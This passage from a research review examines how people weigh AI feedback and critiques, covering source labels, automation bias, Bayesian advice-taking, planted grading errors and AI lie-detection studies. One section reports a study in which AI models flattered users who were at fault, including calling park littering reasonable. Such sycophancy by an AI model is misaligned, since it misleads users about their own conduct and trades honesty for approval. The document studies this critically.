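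Morris and Maes measured the effect of the label by comparing the two groups that waited 60 seconds. People who believed the feedback came from the teaching assistant spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, compared with 741 for people who knew it came from an AI. The difference fell just short of the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes. The two groups did not differ detectably in the length or complexity of their programs, or in how helpful they rated the feedback.

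But this comparison leaves out 23 of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group, who said at the end that they had not believed a human wrote the feedback. They did worse than people who were told their feedback came from an AI, writing shorter and simpler programs. 26% of them reported skimming the feedback, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups.

Excluding the doubters weakens the comparison, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but did not assign belief. Believers and doubters were similar in coding experience, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but the question about belief came after the tutorial, and people who had enjoyed it may have been readier to think that a person was helping them. Combining the two groups removes the human label's advantage. Relative to the group that waited 60 seconds for AI feedback, believers spent about 0.61 standard deviations more time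 on the task and doubters about 0.70 less, so the differences roughly cancel out. On program complexity, the combined group scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the AI-feedback group.

People can also miss a label entirely. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports on a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to readers' ratings. Only about 42% of those who saw the labeled text reported that it had mentioned a source. The experiment is useful evidence about small labels on web pages, but we can learn little from it about how people respond when they know an AI is criticizing them.

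### Credibility, feelings and changes to the work

Researchers measure source effects with at least three kinds of outcome: how credible the critic seems, how the recipient feels, and whether the work changes or improves. A label can affect one of these without affecting the others, though researchers often treat them as measures of the same thing.

Studies have found opposite effects of an AI label on credibility. Vu and colleagues describe experiments by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people found a feedback provider more trustworthy, and especially more expert, when they thought it was an AI. They also describe an experiment by Abendschein and colleagues in which people rated a grader higher on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill when they thought the grader was human. These differences did not consistently carry over to ratings of the feedback itself.

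Nazaretsky and colleagues asked students to rate feedback before and after learning whether a human or an AI had written it. According to Vu and colleagues, ratings of the AI's feedback fell after the disclosure, especially in how genuine it seemed, and students rated human providers as more credible. Since the same students rated the same text twice, a change in quality can't explain the drop. But asking people to rate a text again after revealing its author hints that the author should matter, which may have exaggerated the effect. The study measured students' opinions of the feedback, so it doesn't show whether they would have used it less.

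Vu and colleagues studied how students felt about tutoring labelled as human or AI. They recruited 27 students from introductory computer science courses to explain in plain English what short pieces of code did. Each student had two text-chat sessions, one with a "human tutor" and one with an "AI tutor", in random order. The same researcher played both tutors, following the same guidelines. The researcher knew which tutor they were playing for the first ten students, then used a neutral account name to avoid knowing.

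| What students rated | Maximum score | Median, "human" tutor | Median, "AI" tutor | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for their autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Feeling connected to the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Because they made four comparisons, Vu and colleagues required a *p*-value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that threshold. The interviews support the gap in connection, since eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about them. They also suggest that the label made little difference to how students judged the teaching. Thirteen said the two tutors' feedback felt similar, and complaints about nitpicking were about equally common for both. The study did not check whether students believed the labels, and several said the "human" sounded like an AI, so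 the results may understate the differences.

Students excused mistakes under both labels, though sometimes for different reasons. When the "AI" accepted a wrong answer, one student blamed AI's poor memory. When the "human" rejected a correct answer and then reversed the decision, another student said, "We humans make mistakes." These are only two cases, but they suggest that a person can be equally forgiving of a human and an AI while expecting different mistakes from each.

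Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) report larger effects on feelings in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*. They had 192 Hungarian employees read the same short performance review and imagine receiving it. The review praised their handling of deadlines and told them to pay more attention to joint discussions. People rated their willingness to correct the mistake at 6.02 out of 7 when told that their supervisor had written the review personally, and at 4.43 when told that the supervisor had used AI-generated feedback without changing it. They also felt worse about the AI version and expected it to harm their relationship with the supervisor.

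The gap is large, but people were predicting their own behavior in an imaginary situation. The AI version also described a supervisor who couldn't be bothered to edit the review, and people may have been reacting to that more than to the AI. The other two versions support this reading, because neither made people significantly less willing to correct the mistake than the fully human review did. Willingness was 5.56 when the supervisor wrote the review and polished it with AI, and 5.18 when the supervisor checked and approved an AI draft. When a programmer chooses to run an AI critic, its feedback doesn't imply that a supervisor was neglectful.

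The largest experiment to measure how people changed their work after feedback found no effect from labeling the feedback as human or AI. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, modeled their task on Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. In the experiment, 893 American Democrats and Republicans each wrote a note about a political post, read feedback on it and then revised it. GPT-4 wrote all the feedback, but about half the participants were told it came from a human expert.

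The feedback either argued against the note, supported it or restated it. Mohammadi and Yasseri measured how closely each revised note resembled the feedback, on a scale where 1 means a near-perfect match. When a note concerned a post from the opposing party and the feedback argued against the note, the average similarity was 0.777 under the AI label and 0.762 under the human one. With supportive feedback, the averages were 0.822 and 0.803. The revised notes were slightly closer to the feedback under the AI label, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

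Similarity is a rough measure of uptake. A writer who repeats a counterargument to rebut it will score high, as will one who ignores feedback that restates the note. Revised notes resembled opposing feedback less than neutral feedback, which Mohammadi and Yasseri take as a sign that people resisted being contradicted. This finding is hard to interpret, because even an unrevised note would resemble a paraphrase of itself more than an argument against it.

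Another 1,354 people rated how helpful the notes were before and after revision. Notes that ended up closer to the feedback were more likely to have improved, and Mohammadi and Yasseri report that this link was strongest for feedback that argued against the writer. On a log-odds scale, the estimate among Republican raters was 3.82 for opposing feedback and 2.24 for supportive feedback. Among Democratic raters, the two were nearly equal, at 3.71 and 3.66. Participants chose how much of the feedback to use, so the better writers may have used more of it.

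The experiment also can't show whether the label affects people's ability to tell good objections from bad ones. GPT-4 had instructions to argue against the note whether or not it was right, so sometimes the best response would have been to leave the note alone. The raters also judged helpfulness rather than accuracy.

According to Vu and colleagues, an older experiment by Lipnevich and Smith gave college students detailed feedback on their essays, labeled as coming from either an instructor or a computer. Here too, the label made little difference to how well the students then performed. The call center is therefore the clearest case of a label changing what people do. Unlike in the essay and note-writing studies, the feedback there came every day for a month, from an employer, to people who feared for their jobs.

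### Does the kind of task matter?

Morris and Maes gave every participant both technical and creative feedback, so they could test whether people accept an AI's correction of a programming error but not its opinion of a drawing. Participants found the technical comments more helpful, but the size of this preference did not differ detectably between those who believed the feedback came from a teaching assistant and those who knew it came from an AI.

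Abel, Dawi and colleagues (*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, 2026) studied a task that depends heavily on taste. They asked 1,491 American volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank, and told them either an AI or a group of people would judge how effective the messages were. The volunteers wrote before receiving any feedback, so the first part of the experiment measured how people work when they *expect* an AI to judge them.

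Volunteers thought the AI would be less fair, less transparent and worse at identifying effective messages than a human. Those less committed to fighting food shortages spent 36 to 40 seconds (12 to 14%) less on their message when they expected an AI to judge it. More committed volunteers showed no detectable change. Paying for highly rated messages made people work longer overall but did not remove this difference.

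Abel and colleagues also tried to make the AI's standards seem more human by truthfully telling one group that it would consider how sympathetic, emotionally moving and relatable a message was. These volunteers came to expect the AI to reward emotional language, but they didn't think it would judge any better, and the information did not significantly change how hard they worked. They seem to have doubted that a machine could apply human criteria well.

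Abel and colleagues estimate that doubts about the AI's ability accounted for only about 10 of the 41 seconds lost among the less committed volunteers. Even a well-publicized record of accuracy might therefore not restore most of the lost effort. The experiment had no comparison task with objective answers, so it can't show that the subjective nature of the writing caused the loss. The AI label also reduced effort at the call center, where mistakes were fairly clear-cut.

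### Praise and criticism

A critique is negative by definition, but much of the feedback in these experiments mixed criticism with encouragement. If people distrust an AI's praise more than its criticism, the average response to mixed feedback will overstate how much they discount its critiques.

Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. In a follow-up to the essay experiment, Lipnevich and Smith found that some students dismissed praise from the "computer" because they assumed it gave everyone the same compliments. One student in Vu and colleagues' study objected to the AI tutor's "haha" because it wasn't really laughing. Others welcomed the encouragement, and one found "nice thinking" a useful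 sign of being on the right track.

People question an AI's praise more, perhaps because a compliment is partly a claim about the speaker's feelings, which an AI may not have. A critique is usually about the work, so its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. For example, a triangle with all its corners at one point is invisible whoever points it out. Criticism from an AI may also be easier to take. Five of Vu and colleagues' students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor, and one said that an AI "wouldn't judge" their mistakes.

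By contrast, the follow-up to the food bank experiment suggests that a low score from an AI can be *more* discouraging than one from a human. A week after writing their messages, volunteers learned whether they had scored above or below the median, and Abel and colleagues invited them to write a campaign slogan for no extra pay. Among volunteers who had not been offered performance pay, those with a below-median score from the AI spent about 13 seconds (about 20%) less on the slogan than those with a below-median score from people. There was no such drop after an above-median score, and the evidence for the drop itself is borderline.

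The bad news in that experiment came with no reasons for the volunteers to check. The label might matter less when a critique identifies a specific fault, but it still had an effect at the call center. The emails there quoted each mistake and offered better wording, and employees who knew that the AI had written the emails still corrected fewer mistakes.

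## When the AI contradicts or accuses

Every email at the call center contained bad news, regardless of the author it named. People can resist a critique because of its content, and that resistance can have at least three separate causes.

Three reactions can affect how people respond when an AI contradicts them or accuses someone else. The first is egocentric discounting, in which people favor their own view over anyone else's. The second is dislike of being contradicted, which can persist even after people change their minds. A labeler might accept the critic's correction that a coat costs $96 and still rate the critic poorly or switch it off. The third is reluctance to endorse an accusation against someone else. A peer reviewer told by an AI that an author invented data may hesitate before forming any opinion of the paper, because a false charge would harm the author.

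These causes would lead to different behavior. People who favor their own view would resist an opinion kinder than theirs as much as a harsher one, and would resist more the more confident they are. People who dislike being contradicted would think less of a critic that disagrees with them, whether or not they follow its advice. People who are reluctant to accuse others would resist the verdict "this is a lie" more than "this is true".

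### When the AI disagrees

Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) gave 482 US adults dilemmas with no right answer and compared how they reacted when an AI agreed or disagreed with them. Agreement raised people's confidence, but disagreement did not significantly lower it. People also rated the AI as more machine-like when it disagreed.

An experiment on self-diagnosis seems to point the other way. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded AI voice then recommended a diagnosis and explained it in two or three sentences, and people chose again. The researchers scripted the AI to agree with each person on four of eight cases and disagree on the other four. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time after the AI contradicted them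 and 1.2% of the time after it confirmed their choice.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. People have almost no reason to change an answer the AI has confirmed, so a count of changed answers will nearly always show a larger effect for contradiction. The results match on confidence, which both experiments measured. In the self-diagnosis experiment, average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 after confirmation and fell only from 4.42 to 4.34 after contradiction.

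The tasks also differed, since symptoms have a cause that an AI might know better than a layperson, while nobody is an authority on a dilemma with no right answer. But people can change their minds even when several answers are defensible. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparably good stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. Those who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, yet judged its advice *less* correct. They had more room to move, but judging the advice less correct did not stop it from influencing them.

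Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the lopsided change in confidence as confirmation bias, which means giving more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence when the AI contradicts them as they gain when it confirms their view. That would be true if people had rated their confidence in the same diagnosis both times. But people who switched diagnoses gave their second rating to the new diagnosis, and this alone can produce the lopsided change.

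Suppose an AI picks the right diagnosis out of three 70% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to pick either wrong one. Two people who follow Bayes' rule exactly would respond like this:

| First beliefs about the three diagnoses | Confidence in chosen diagnosis at first | After the AI agrees | After the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50% | 82% | 61% (switches to the AI's diagnosis) |
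| 80%, 10%, 10% | 80% | 95% | 59% (keeps own diagnosis) |

Averaged over the two people, confidence rises by about 24 points after agreement and falls by only 5 after disagreement, although neither is biased. The real participants split the same way. Those who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence, and those who switched gained 0.24.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the cases where people kept their first diagnosis, and the gap between confirmation and contradiction remained. But this second analysis leaves out everyone the AI persuaded, so it understates how much contradiction affected people. The experiment also can't show whether people changed their minds too often or too rarely, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

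The increase in confidence after agreement is harmful when both the person and the AI are wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. A labeler is in a similar position after approving a faulty answer and seeing that the critic has not flagged it.

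### Confident accusations

A lie detector accuses someone each time it classifies a statement as false. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident were true. The writers might have lied to get more money from an insurer, for example. Each person read ten accounts, half of them lies, alongside the predictions of an AI described as either 54% or 89% accurate. The AI was fictitious, but the researchers made its predictions correct about as often as described.

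The AI's prediction appeared on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), with five levels of confidence between the midpoint and each end. People answered on the same scale. Their answers were further from the AI's predictions when it was more confident, especially when it predicted a lie. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to an accurate AI when it was more confident. On average, people answered 19.4 points higher (more trusting) than the AI when it predicted a lie, and 5.3 points lower when it predicted the truth.

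These adjustments did not improve on the AI's predictions. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen true account scored higher than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing would give 0.5. People who saw the more accurate AI's predictions reached 0.76, while the AI alone reached 0.90. With the less accurate AI, people reached 0.57 and the AI alone 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

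Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies, so a very confident AI seems overconfident to them. People who thought they could outperform the AI did depart further from its predictions, but the correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how far people departed. The researchers also asked about this belief after the task, when people may have been justifying what they had done. Belief in one's own ability also doesn't explain why people resisted predictions of lying more than predictions of truth. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, the main results did not change.

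Loconte and colleagues' other explanation comes from truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. They add that falsely accusing someone has bad social consequences. This explanation does predict the difference between lies and truths, but it combines a belief that most people are honest with a reluctance to accuse them because of the consequences. An experiment could separate the two by varying what happens to the accused. In this study nothing happened to anyone, which suggests that the belief had more influence.

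The scale can explain much of people's apparent resistance to confident predictions. Someone with no opinion about an account might always answer halfway between the midpoint and the AI's prediction. If the AI gives −10, this person answers −5, which is 5 points away from the prediction. If the AI gives −44, they answer −22, which is 22 points away. The weight of advice is 0.5 both times, so this person gives confident predictions no less weight.

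Loconte and colleagues did not record what people thought before seeing the AI's prediction, so the weight people gave it is unknown. But people without special training detect lies at about chance level, so their unaided opinions should have been much the same whatever the AI predicted. On that assumption, the reported averages imply a weight of about 0.4 for the AI described as 54% accurate and 0.6 for the one described as 89% accurate. They also imply that people's own opinions were 12 to 18 points on the trusting side of the midpoint, which is enough to produce the difference between lies and truths.

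These rough weights suggest that people relied too much on the less accurate AI and too little on the more accurate one. An AI that is right 54% of the time deserves almost no weight, but people gave it a good deal. Someone who can't detect lies should give most of the weight to an AI that is right 89% of the time, and people gave it less than that. They noticed the difference in accuracy but responded to it much too weakly.

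The researchers assigned the AI's confidence levels at random, so its high-confidence predictions were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. Participants had no way of knowing this, but their wariness of the AI's confidence was not a mistake in itself. The experiment therefore can't show that people wrongly reject an AI's confidence when it is justified.

People may also accept an AI's accusations more readily when they have asked for them. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people were less willing to accuse others without an AI's support. Those who chose to see the AI's predictions followed its accusations more often than those who saw them automatically. But the people who chose to look may have trusted the AI more to begin with, so this doesn't prove that asking makes people more receptive.

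Reluctance to accuse probably matters less when a labeler is checking a model's arithmetic, since no person's reputation is at stake. The labeler might still start by assuming an answer is right, which is sensible if most answers are.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to what they already know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

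When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate. The radiologists therefore had useful information to add to the AI's estimates, but they combined the two badly.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist's estimate changed. In simplified form:

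log(final odds) = *d* · log(own odds) + *b* · log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which that evidence should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the information correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

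A simple example shows how these errors push in opposite directions. Suppose a patient initially has a 50% chance of disease, which is odds of 1. The radiologist sees a shadow that makes the odds 4, or 80%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also a faint mark that doubles the odds, so its own estimate corresponds to odds of 8. Only the mark is new to the radiologist. With *d* set to 1 for simplicity, the possible results are:

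| How the radiologist uses the AI's estimate | Final odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, counting only the new mark | 4 × 2 = 8 | 89% |
| Counts the shadow twice | 4 × 8 = 32 | 97% |
| Counts only the mark, but gives it a weight of 0.26 | 4 × 2<sup>0.26</sup> ≈ 4.8 | 83% |
| Makes both errors | 4 × 8<sup>0.26</sup> ≈ 6.9 | 87% |

The radiologist ends up close to the right answer by luck, because double-counting makes them too sure, underweighting makes them not sure enough, and the two errors nearly cancel.

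Giving the AI's estimate a low weight no longer works when its additional evidence points away from disease. Suppose the AI sees the shadow, but also a detail that halves the odds of disease, so its own estimate is 67% (odds of 2 to 1). The radiologist should lower their estimate from 80% to 67%. But if they treat the AI's 67% as fresh evidence of disease, they will raise their estimate instead, to 83% with a weight of 0.26. A lower weight would make this error smaller, but any positive weight would still raise the estimate.

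Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists less accurate in these cases. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would push them in the right direction without going too far, and accuracy improved substantially. In the remaining 52.4%, it would push them in the right direction but possibly too far, and accuracy fell somewhat. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, which explains how radiologists could respond to a good AI without becoming more accurate overall.

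Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who ignore how much an AI's evidence overlaps with their own. They show mathematically that the amount of overlap determines whether the AI's advice helps these people. In the model, they benefit from an AI that draws on mostly different evidence. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

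This complicates the advice to trust a good AI more. In the first example, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap would go from 87% to 97%, further from the correct 89%. The same can happen to a labeler who already doubts step 3 and then sees a critic flag it. If the critic has noticed the same thing, its flag adds less evidence than the labeler would expect from its overall hit rate and false-alarm rate.

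A written critique may make this error easier to avoid. The radiologists saw only probabilities, so they couldn't tell which features of the X-ray had produced them. If a critique names the fault, people can check whether they had already noticed it. Agarwal and colleagues did not test explanations, and they leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI.

### Confidence in one's own judgment

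The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which raises the question of who tends to underweight AI advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people in the United States looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then told them "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their estimate. The researchers removed a few pairs of estimates that ran over the time limit, leaving 60,252.

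The AI was right about 76% of the faces, and people's first estimates were on the correct side of 50% about 62% of the time. This rose to 66% after they saw the AI's advice, less than a third of the improvement they would have made by always following it. The AI was more accurate than the first estimates of 98.4% of participants, so almost nobody had good reason to favor their own judgment.

Participants who were nearly certain moved the furthest when the AI contradicted them. Those who gave a person at most a 10% chance of being over 21 raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI said "Over 21". Those who started between 40% and 50% rose by only about 8 points. Bayes' rule would take someone from 2.5% to about 7%, and from 45% to about 69%, if the AI's errors were independent of the participant's. The correlation between the AI's answers and the participants' own was low,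 at 0.23.

By this standard, people who were unsure gave the AI too little weight and people who were nearly certain gave it too much. But the calculation treats the first estimate as justified. People who are right 62% of the time overall probably shouldn't be 97.5% sure very often, so a large drop in confidence may partly correct an estimate that was too extreme.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described the averages better than a modified version of Bayes' rule. Under the simple rule, when the AI's answer is "Over 21", people whose estimate is below 68% move it 41% of the way to 68%, and people whose estimate is already higher don't change it. The rule predicts that an estimate of 2.5% rises to 29% and one of 45% rises to 54%, which is close to what people did. It describes only the average, since people left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, often because the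 AI already agreed with them.

The rule also helps explain the lie-detection results. Someone who always moves a fixed fraction of the way towards an AI's answer will move further when the gap is larger, but will also end up further from the AI. The same behavior can therefore look responsive to strong disagreement when researchers measure how far people moved, as Kovach and colleagues did, and resistant when they measure the distance that remained, as Loconte and colleagues did.

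In a survey after the task, people who reported more confidence in their first estimates had given the AI less weight. Those who scored 20 points higher on the 100-point confidence scale gave it about 0.06 less weight, compared with an average weight of 0.34. Kovach and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may do harm twice, by making people's first estimates too extreme and then by making them hold on to those estimates. This is a correlation, and confidence was measured after the task, so confidence may not be the cause. But an earlier study of the same task by Caplin and colleagues points in the same direction. Among equally able people, those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI.

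Telling people how accurate the AI was did not help. Kovach and colleagues gave half the participants its overall accuracy and its rates of correct answers for people over and under 21, but these participants revised their estimates much as the others did. Both groups put the AI's accuracy at about 67 or 68% on average, so few can have thought it useless. They may instead have misjudged their own accuracy. Feedback on their own errors might have helped more, but the researchers gave none.

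There is little evidence that people hold on to their views more firmly because the adviser is an AI. None of these experiments compared a contradicting AI with a contradicting human, but Kovach and colleagues reanalyzed data from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues that did. Identical advice changed people's beliefs similarly whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, as in most of the experiments on labeled feedback.

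### Whether people choose a candid critic

People can learn from a critic they dislike, as the stock-ranking experiment suggests, but only if they keep using it. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* describes research by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues, who gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When other users had decided that the poster was at fault, the models still affirmed the poster's behavior 51% of the time. One poster had left trash in a park with no bins, and a model answered that this was perfectly reasonable.

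Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming AI or a non-affirming one. Those who talked to the affirming AI were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted their AI more and preferred it to one that told them they might be wrong.

Because this comparison is between two AIs, some of the difference may come from the non-affirming AI making people *less* sure of themselves. That would be encouraging, since it would mean a short conversation can lead people to reconsider a conflict they have a personal stake in. But the people who might benefit most from a non-affirming AI would also be inclined to choose the affirming one.

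Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives companies "perverse incentives", because the feature that does harm also keeps people coming back. A company that selects or trains a critic by how much users like it could end up with one that finds fewer faults, or raises only those users don't mind hearing about. The risk is greatest where people choose their own tools. A programmer can turn off an irritating AI reviewer, while a labeler usually uses the critic their employer provides.

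The preference for affirmation may also be weaker in technical work. A programmer wants the code to run, and a bug that a flattering reviewer overlooks will still cause a failure later. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend, however, may mainly want support, and no test will prove them wrong. Cheng told the US broadcaster NPR that AI models also praise users' code and writing too readily, but the experiment covered only personal conflicts.

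## When people accept wrong critiques

A critic can report faults that don't exist, and someone who believes it will damage good work. For example, a labeler would do this by accepting the false objection to step 2 of the coat problem. Researchers can measure how often people accept false objections by planting them in an AI's output, but it is harder to find out why people accept them.

### Automation bias and other explanations

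The usual explanation is automation bias, which researchers studied in aviation and healthcare long before language models existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make a commission error when they follow a wrong output, such as the objection to step 2. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as a labeler might if the critic passed over step 3.

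Automation bias is defined by how someone reached a decision, so accepting a wrong critique does not prove it. The labeler may have looked carefully and still been influenced by anchoring, the pull of a number or claim seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. Or the labeler may have suspected that the critique was wrong but accepted it to avoid writing the justification required to reject it. Deferring can also be sensible if the critic is usually right and its claim is hard to check.

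These explanations for why people accept wrong critiques predict different behavior. If the cause is anchoring, a number should sway people even when they know it is random. If people are saving effort, they should accept fewer wrong critiques once rejecting them becomes easy. If they are sensibly deferring to the critic, they should defer less as its record worsens. To establish automation bias, researchers need evidence that people looked less carefully because the machine had given an answer.

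People can make errors by deferring to a system even when deferring is sensible overall. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which a computer system that warned of prescribing errors reduced those errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. Participants missed 28.7% more errors when the system failed to warn them than when they had no system. If the first two percentages are measured against the same unaided error rate, relying on the system reduces errors overall when it is right more than about 60% of the time.

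People adjust to an AI's record, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it on new ones, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one failure and $0.21 among those who had seen five. Bids based only on the observed success rate would have fallen from $0.45 to $0.25. People had to write their own prompts, which may explain why they bid so little for the better tool. But if this lowered bids for both tools in the same proportion, a bid of $0.27 for the better one would imply $0.15 for the worse one, less than the $0.21 people bid.

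Sometimes the explanations for why people accept wrong critiques are nearly impossible to separate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but wrong AI advice overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%, which the paper calls automation bias. The AI's estimates also influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did, which the paper interprets as anchoring.

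Suppose the true figure is 40%, and a pathologist first estimates 40%, then sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The AI's estimate has made the answer worse, but the pathologist may have reasoned carefully, because averaging is a sound policy when two estimates are equally reliable. The pathologist could also have anchored on 60%, or split the difference to avoid counting cells again. The experts relied on the AI more when rushed, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since they could have been saving effort or rightly trusting their own hurried estimates less. Some of the 7% may even be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because nobody made a second estimate without the AI.

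### Catching planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts could spot bad scores from an AI that judges teaching videos. The AI scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives its reasons. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

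The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least 2 points. After discarding errors that an expert could not have recognized from the video alone, they had 26 planted errors, of which 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores (those within 1 point of the researchers' reference score), so they could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by 2 points and 55% of those off by 4.

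The experts caught 51% of the over-praise and only 40% of the over-criticism. Harsh verdicts may seem more credible, perhaps because they suggest the critic noticed something the expert missed. But the comparison rests on 9 errors of one kind and 17 of the other, and some may simply have been easier to spot.

The value of an expert's objection also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Only 6 of the 86 scores that the researchers left alone were more than 1 point from the reference. At that error rate, if experts caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct scores, only about a quarter of their objections would be justified. Telling them to be more suspicious might therefore do more harm than good, unless it also made them better at recognizing errors.

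Spotting an error had little to do with whether experts changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognized a problem without acting on it. But the experts had scored each video before seeing the AI's score. An expert who had given a 4 and then saw the AI give a 1 could object by giving the AI's score a low agreement rating and keep the 4, which was usually the right response.

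Experts could also miss an error without being misled by it. An expert who rated their agreement with the AI's bad score as a neutral 3 had not caught the error, but might still have kept a good rating. Only 17% of the revisions made after a planted error moved toward the false score and away from the reference. That is about 11 of the 312 ratings that planted errors could have affected, far fewer than the 56% miss rate might suggest. Scoring the videos first may have protected the experts, but the study had no group that skipped this step. A labeler who edits the AI's score directly lacks this protection, because any error they miss goes into the final label.

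The AI also found faults that the experts had missed. One biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts had accepted the video as essentially correct. One of them wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge. Deferring to the AI would have helped that expert, but if the AI had objected just as confidently to a correct statement, the expert could not have recognized that the objection was wrong.

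### Harsh grades under an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether people are less likely to correct a verdict that is too harsh than one that is too lenient. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's five answers, a list stating which were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed one was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed one was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

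| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less well when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. The raw averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label had no detectable effect on how well teachers corrected the lenient grade, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

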